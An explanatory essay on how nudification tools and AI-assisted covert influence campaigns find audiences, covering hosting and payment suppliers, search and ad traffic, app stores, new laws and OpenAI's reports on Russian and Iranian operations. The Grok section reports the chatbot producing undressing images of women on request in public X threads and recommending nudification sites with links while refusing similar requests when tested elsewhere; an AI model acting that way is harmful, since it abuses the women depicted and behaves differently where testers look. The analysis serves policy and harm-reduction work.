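Most people who want a faked image use an app or website that somebody else has built on a downloaded model, and never visit a model host themselves. They find the app or website through a search engine, an advertisement or a friend. Researchers have studied this last stage mainly for nudification, in which software turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a sexual image, and for covert political influence campaigns, which try to spread false or slanted stories to the public. Propaganda needs an audience to have any effect, but a nudified picture can do harm even if very few people see it.

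### What a nudification site buys from others

Operators of nudification sites need little technology of their own. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue in London, reports that the tools typically run on general image generators such as Stable Diffusion or Flux. The operator adds an upload button, a payment page and a lot of marketing. Customers usually get one to five free images, then pay as little as 10 cents for each additional one.

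Lakatos's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* reviewed 85 nudify sites in 2025 for Indicator, a publication about digital deception. Indicator estimated that the sites had 18.5 million visitors in an average month and earned about $36 million a year. (Thred's *AI nudify websites are reportedly making millions* repeats both figures but gives the visitors as a six-month total.) That is about 16 cents per visitor each month. If every buyer bought one $10 bundle of credits, a common offer, about one monthly visitor in 60 would be paying. Most visitors therefore seem to be trying the free images or just looking, and a small obstacle might deter many of them.

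In March 2026 ISD found 181 sites with over 40 million unique visitors a month. It searched more widely than before and included face-swapping and clothes-changing tools, so the audience has not necessarily doubled.

Both studies found that the sites depend on a few ordinary technology companies.

| What the site needs | Suppliers | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting or content delivery | Amazon, Cloudflare | 62 of 85 (Lakatos) |
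| Content delivery and front-end hosting | Cloudflare, Vercel | 132 of 181 (ISD) |
| Domain name | Namecheap | 65 of 181 (ISD) |
| Sign-in with an existing account | Google | 53 of 85 (Lakatos) |
| Card payment | Square, Stripe, PayPal | named on 39, 27 and 20 of 181 (ISD) |

The payment figures are the least certain, because ISD counted company names and software on the sites without checking whether the payments worked. ISD found no evidence that the payment or infrastructure companies knew what they were supporting.

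Cloudflare and Vercel could disrupt almost three-quarters of the sites in ISD's sample, but the operators could quickly move to other suppliers. Many operators also run several sites at once. Nine of the domains led to the same internet address and used the same icon, so a customer who finds one closed may be sent to another.

Payment companies, which forced Civitai to delete its models of real people, have less power over nudification sites. ISD traced payments on 28 of the busier sites and found that a button marked "pay by card" often led to a cryptocurrency service. One site recruited people to accept money through their personal Venmo or Cash App accounts and pass it on. At least four accepted Telegram Stars, a currency that users of the messaging app Telegram can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. Apple's and Google's payment systems can therefore help fund nudification, although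 both companies forbid nudification apps.

### Where the visitors come from

ISD also estimated how people reached the ten most popular sites between December 2025 and February 2026.

| Route | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 84.5 million | 52.5% |
| Search results | 40.3 million | 25% |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16% |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% |
| Display advertising | 4.4 million | 2.7% |

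Counts of online mentions make X look much more important than counts of visits do. 404 Media describes a study that found 410,592 mentions of such tools over five years, more than 70 percent of them on X. Many came from bots. *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, Patane's report for the research company Graphika, identified about 45,000 probably automated X accounts that had promoted a single service more than 74,000 times. The posts he examined from the busiest accounts got little or no response. In ISD's data, X supplied 1.3 million visits, less than 1 percent of the total. Deleting the bots would therefore hardly affect the sites' traffic.

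Search engines matter much more. When ISD searched for nudification tools on Google, Bing and Yahoo, all three showed links to them on the first page of results. If these companies hid the tools and nobody found another way in, the ten sites would directly lose a quarter of their visits. The total loss would probably be larger, because people also use search engines to find articles that link to the sites. The change would affect first-time users, who may be the easiest to discourage, but not regular customers who already know the address.

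Marketers have already found ways to stay in search results. Patane found advertisements for the tools in PDF files that somebody had planted on dozens of government and university websites, which search engines tend to trust. The marketers earn a share of what the customers they recruit spend. One service claims to have paid them $2.6 million, at up to 40 percent of revenue. That would imply at least $6.5 million in sales, but Patane could not verify the claim.

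Advertising accounts for few visits, but this share probably understates its influence because a person who first sees an ad may come back directly. In June 2025 Meta promised to crack down on ads for nudification apps and sued the Hong Kong company behind CrushAI, a group of these apps that had advertised on its platforms. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) counted at least 9,156 more ads for 11 tools after September 10, bringing Indicator's total for the year to over 25,000. Its *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026) found another 4,431 that had appeared since December 4.

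The lawsuit did not stop the trade, though it may have hurt the defendant. Advertisers avoid Meta's checks by using vague phrases and showing automated reviewers a harmless page instead of the real one. Some of the newer ads led to scams that produced no nude images.

### Two app stores

Apple and Google control most of the official supply of phone apps. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) reported that a January investigation by its Tech Transparency Project found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could make sexualized images of women without their consent. The apps had over 700 million downloads and more than $117 million in revenue, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps*. The download figure is a poor measure of abuse because it includes apps with other uses. DreamFace, for example, had an age rating of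 nine and up in Apple's store.

Both companies removed most of the apps on the list, but ISD still found others easily in March. Tech Transparency Project's follow-up investigation, *Dangerous by Design*, reported that the stores' own search and advertising systems directed users to such apps, 31 of which were rated suitable for minors. In May, EPIC (2026), a US privacy group, joined a coalition of 55 organizations that asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google. ISD repeated its searches in June and found no such apps.

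This is a real improvement, although we can't tell which kind of pressure produced it, since at the end of April Britain had also made it a crime to supply nudification tools. The improvement is narrower than it looks because ISD searched for words that openly advertise undressing. An app that describes itself as a photo editor can do the same thing and remain in the store. To find such apps, Apple and Google would have to test what apps produce, which takes more work than searching their descriptions.

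### Grok

Grok's maker also owns X, so X users could reply to a woman's photograph, ask Grok to change her clothes, and get the altered picture in the same public thread, without needing an account on an obscure website. The woman and her followers could see the picture immediately.

ISD counted over 428,000 posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance between November 2025 and April 1, 2026. Most came between late December and January 11. On January 9 the company limited image generation to paying users, and on January 14 it added safeguards against undressing people. Requests fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, when Grok appeared to have stopped fulfilling them.

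Grok may have refused some requests, and others were humiliating without being sexual, such as a demand to dress a woman in a niqab, so the number of requests doesn't show how many sexual images were made. News coverage also peaked in January, so requests would probably have fallen somewhat without the safeguards. But the safeguards seem to have ended a very public form of abuse within days, far faster than anyone has managed with the independent sites. One company could change the generator for every user without having to find them first.

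Restricting access to paying users was, on its own, a much weaker measure. It would have deterred casual users and made the rest easier to identify, but those who paid could still use the service for abuse.

Despite the later safeguards, ISD could still find sexualized images in late March that Grok had made in December. Patane saw Grok recommend nudification sites, with links, to X users who asked which app had produced a picture. But when ISD asked six chatbots, including Grok, for a list of such tools, all of them refused. The same system can evidently behave differently in a public thread, so testing one version is not enough.

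Nobody knows how many of the people Grok turned away went to another service. ISD reports traffic to the sites for the whole period from December to March and doesn't compare it with earlier months.

### Making an image and spreading it

Laws against faked sexual images either try to stop people from making the images or try to stop the images from spreading.

The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, mainly targets the spread of intimate images. It makes it a crime to publish such images of people without their consent, including faked ones. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a process for removing them, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. They must now remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not forbid making an image and keeping it.

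The EU's new ban targets the making of nonconsensual intimate images. The wording quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) prohibits selling, providing or using an AI system that generates realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A company that breaks the rule can be fined €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) includes abuse detection among the safeguards that can keep other systems legal.

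Britain now has both kinds of law. Since February 2026 it has been illegal to create such an image of an adult or ask someone else to create one. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April, made it an offense to supply the tools and set a 48-hour limit for removing reported images. However, the country's main online safety law still does not fully cover app stores.

There is still little good evidence of what these laws achieve. Indicator found that visits to ten leading sites rose by 4 percent in the six months to October 2025, after the Take It Down Act had passed. The rise is disappointing, but it isn't a fair test of the Act, because the removal duty had not begun and the Act does not ban the sites. The EU's ban did not apply until December 2, 2026.

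Lawsuits have produced more visible results, though on a small scale. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites in August 2024, and his office later said that ten had gone offline or become inaccessible in California. Other sites grew during the same period, and by October 2025 one of the best-known was getting more than twice as many monthly visits as it had the previous winter and spring.

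### What a 48-hour limit can do

A 48-hour removal deadline starts only when somebody reports the image. Suppose half of an image's views come on the first day, and half of the remaining views on each day after that. If the victim reports it as soon as it appears and the platform takes the full 48 hours, removal prevents a quarter of the views. If she takes three days to find and report it, removal prevents only about 3 percent. Late removal is still worthwhile, because an employer or a new partner might search for her name years later.

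Search engines can keep listing faked pornography after the site that hosted it has closed. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with faked pornography, including about one in six of the women. For 26 members, the search index still contained records from websites that had disappeared, some of them seized by the authorities. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to remove all results for a seized domain automatically, which would spare victims from reporting each page.

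The "one in six" figure includes much more than faked images. Shultz and colleagues found live images of eight members, all women. Another 22 members appeared on what they call gateway sites, which put a link to a nudification tool beside a politician's biography or official portrait. These sites encourage abuse without displaying a faked picture, so a rule about removing images may not apply to them. Shultz and colleagues want the EU's ban to cover them.

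They also criticize the EU for having no fixed removal deadline. A deadline would help victims, but it would also encourage platforms to remove lawful posts. Under the Take It Down Act, a platform risks a penalty if it leaves up an illegal image but is protected if it removes lawful material in good faith. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 requests, 500 of them mistaken or dishonest. At $20 per proper check, reviewing them all would cost $200,000. Granting every request unchecked would cost almost nothing but would take down 500 lawful posts, perhaps by adult performers who had consented or by journalists reporting on a scandal.

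Organized groups already misuse reporting systems. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* describes accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement that, among other things, mass-reported dissidents' posts. Such groups could also abuse a fast removal process unless the person who posted the material can appeal and get it restored quickly. Platforms could reduce the problem by hiding a reported image at once and checking it before deleting it.

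Measures against undressing tools threaten less speech, because there are few good reasons to digitally undress an identifiable person without consent. But filters on general image editors will sometimes block swimwear or medical pictures, and search engines that hide every page about "undressing apps" would also hide research and advice for victims.

None of these measures works well against people who make the images at home. ISD found forum users doing this with shared guides. The measures also don't work well on Telegram. When it removes a nudification bot, a replacement soon appears, and some bots show users in advance where to go next.

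### Covert campaigns and their readers

The operator of a political influence campaign wants as many of the right people as possible to see its content. The cases that OpenAI has published suggest that this is still hard, even though language models have made it very easy to produce large amounts of text in any language.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian campaign whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The Russian operators targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They ran a supposed research center and hired local staff, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the staff seem to have produced much of the center's published research themselves.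 The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

The most successful stunt relied much more on people than on text. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom many Poles revile because his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. A Polish news site picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country.

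Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. OpenAI's six-level scale measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. The operation drew a public response from one politician, a fairly modest result for the widest-reaching campaign OpenAI has found.

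The operators of the Iranian campaign invented seven journalists. They wrote long articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, and used ChatGPT to polish them and prepare pitches to editors. They placed nearly 100 articles, including republished ones, in about a dozen mostly small or midsize outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The Middle East Monitor alone published at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists, according to NBC News figures cited by NPR. Another article appeared under one persona's name on the US site Daily Kos, in a section where anyone can publish without editorial review.

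The same operators generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, but these drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI found that efforts to place stories in established media generally seemed to reach more people than efforts that relied on fake social media accounts.

### Is an audience scarcer than text?

Earlier influence operations also suggest that writing was rarely the main obstacle. According to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*, OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo argued in 2024 that AI could increase the volume of propaganda and improve translations but did not solve the problem of distribution. The Newstop Africa campaign had an AI newsreader, but OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the campaign's main X account had 172 followers and no post with more than four retweets. Its YouTube videos averaged about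 5,100 views, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had shared them more widely.

OpenAI checked 36 articles on the website of another Russian front organization and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere, according to Bitdefender. If copied articles serve the operators' purpose, cheaper writing saves them very little.

These cases are not a fair sample, because OpenAI sees only campaigns that use its products and get caught, and a careful operator would be harder to catch. Much of the Russian evidence comes from reports the operators wrote for their superiors, in which they sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to find that its product made little difference.

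The Iranian articles are the best counterargument, because better text helped them win an audience. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the operators write authentically enough for legitimate outlets to publish their work, which a similar campaign would have struggled to do a few years ago. An audience still seems scarcer than text, but a good enough article can reach a publication's readers if the editor believes the author is genuine.

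Checks by editors are therefore a promising way to slow these operations. About a dozen outlets published the Iranian articles, and a video call or a check of the author's earlier work might have exposed several of the seven journalists. These checks would take perhaps half an hour for each new contributor. They could also exclude genuine writers who hide their identity from a repressive government, unless the editor agrees to verify their identity and keep it secret. A determined operator could hire a real person to take the call, as the Russians did with their researchers, but that costs money and adds someone who might reveal the operation.

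Banning the accounts, as OpenAI did, imposes less delay. Both groups had already used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to reach ChatGPT from countries where it is unavailable. They could open new accounts or run an open-weight model. Digital Watch reports that the users linked to Chinese law enforcement continued related work with other tools after ChatGPT refused to help. The bans are still useful because OpenAI's investigation exposed the false authors, and the Middle East Monitor took down their pages. A campaign needs months to build up another credible false journalist, far longer than the afternoon it needs to replace a chatbot.

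### Harm that needs no audience

Distributors can do very little about a cyberattack. If someone uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network, the damage is the same whether or not search engines list the attack or social networks recommend it. A group that steals data may later want publicity to press for a ransom, but by then it is already inside the network. Distributors can also do very little about a person who uses a model to help make a pathogen.

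Some nudification works this way too. A blackmailer can send a faked picture only to the person in it, and the threat works because nobody else has seen it yet. ISD quotes a forum user who wanted a faked image of a woman to put in her own group chat. In either case, a public platform has nothing to remove, so the 48-hour removal period never starts.
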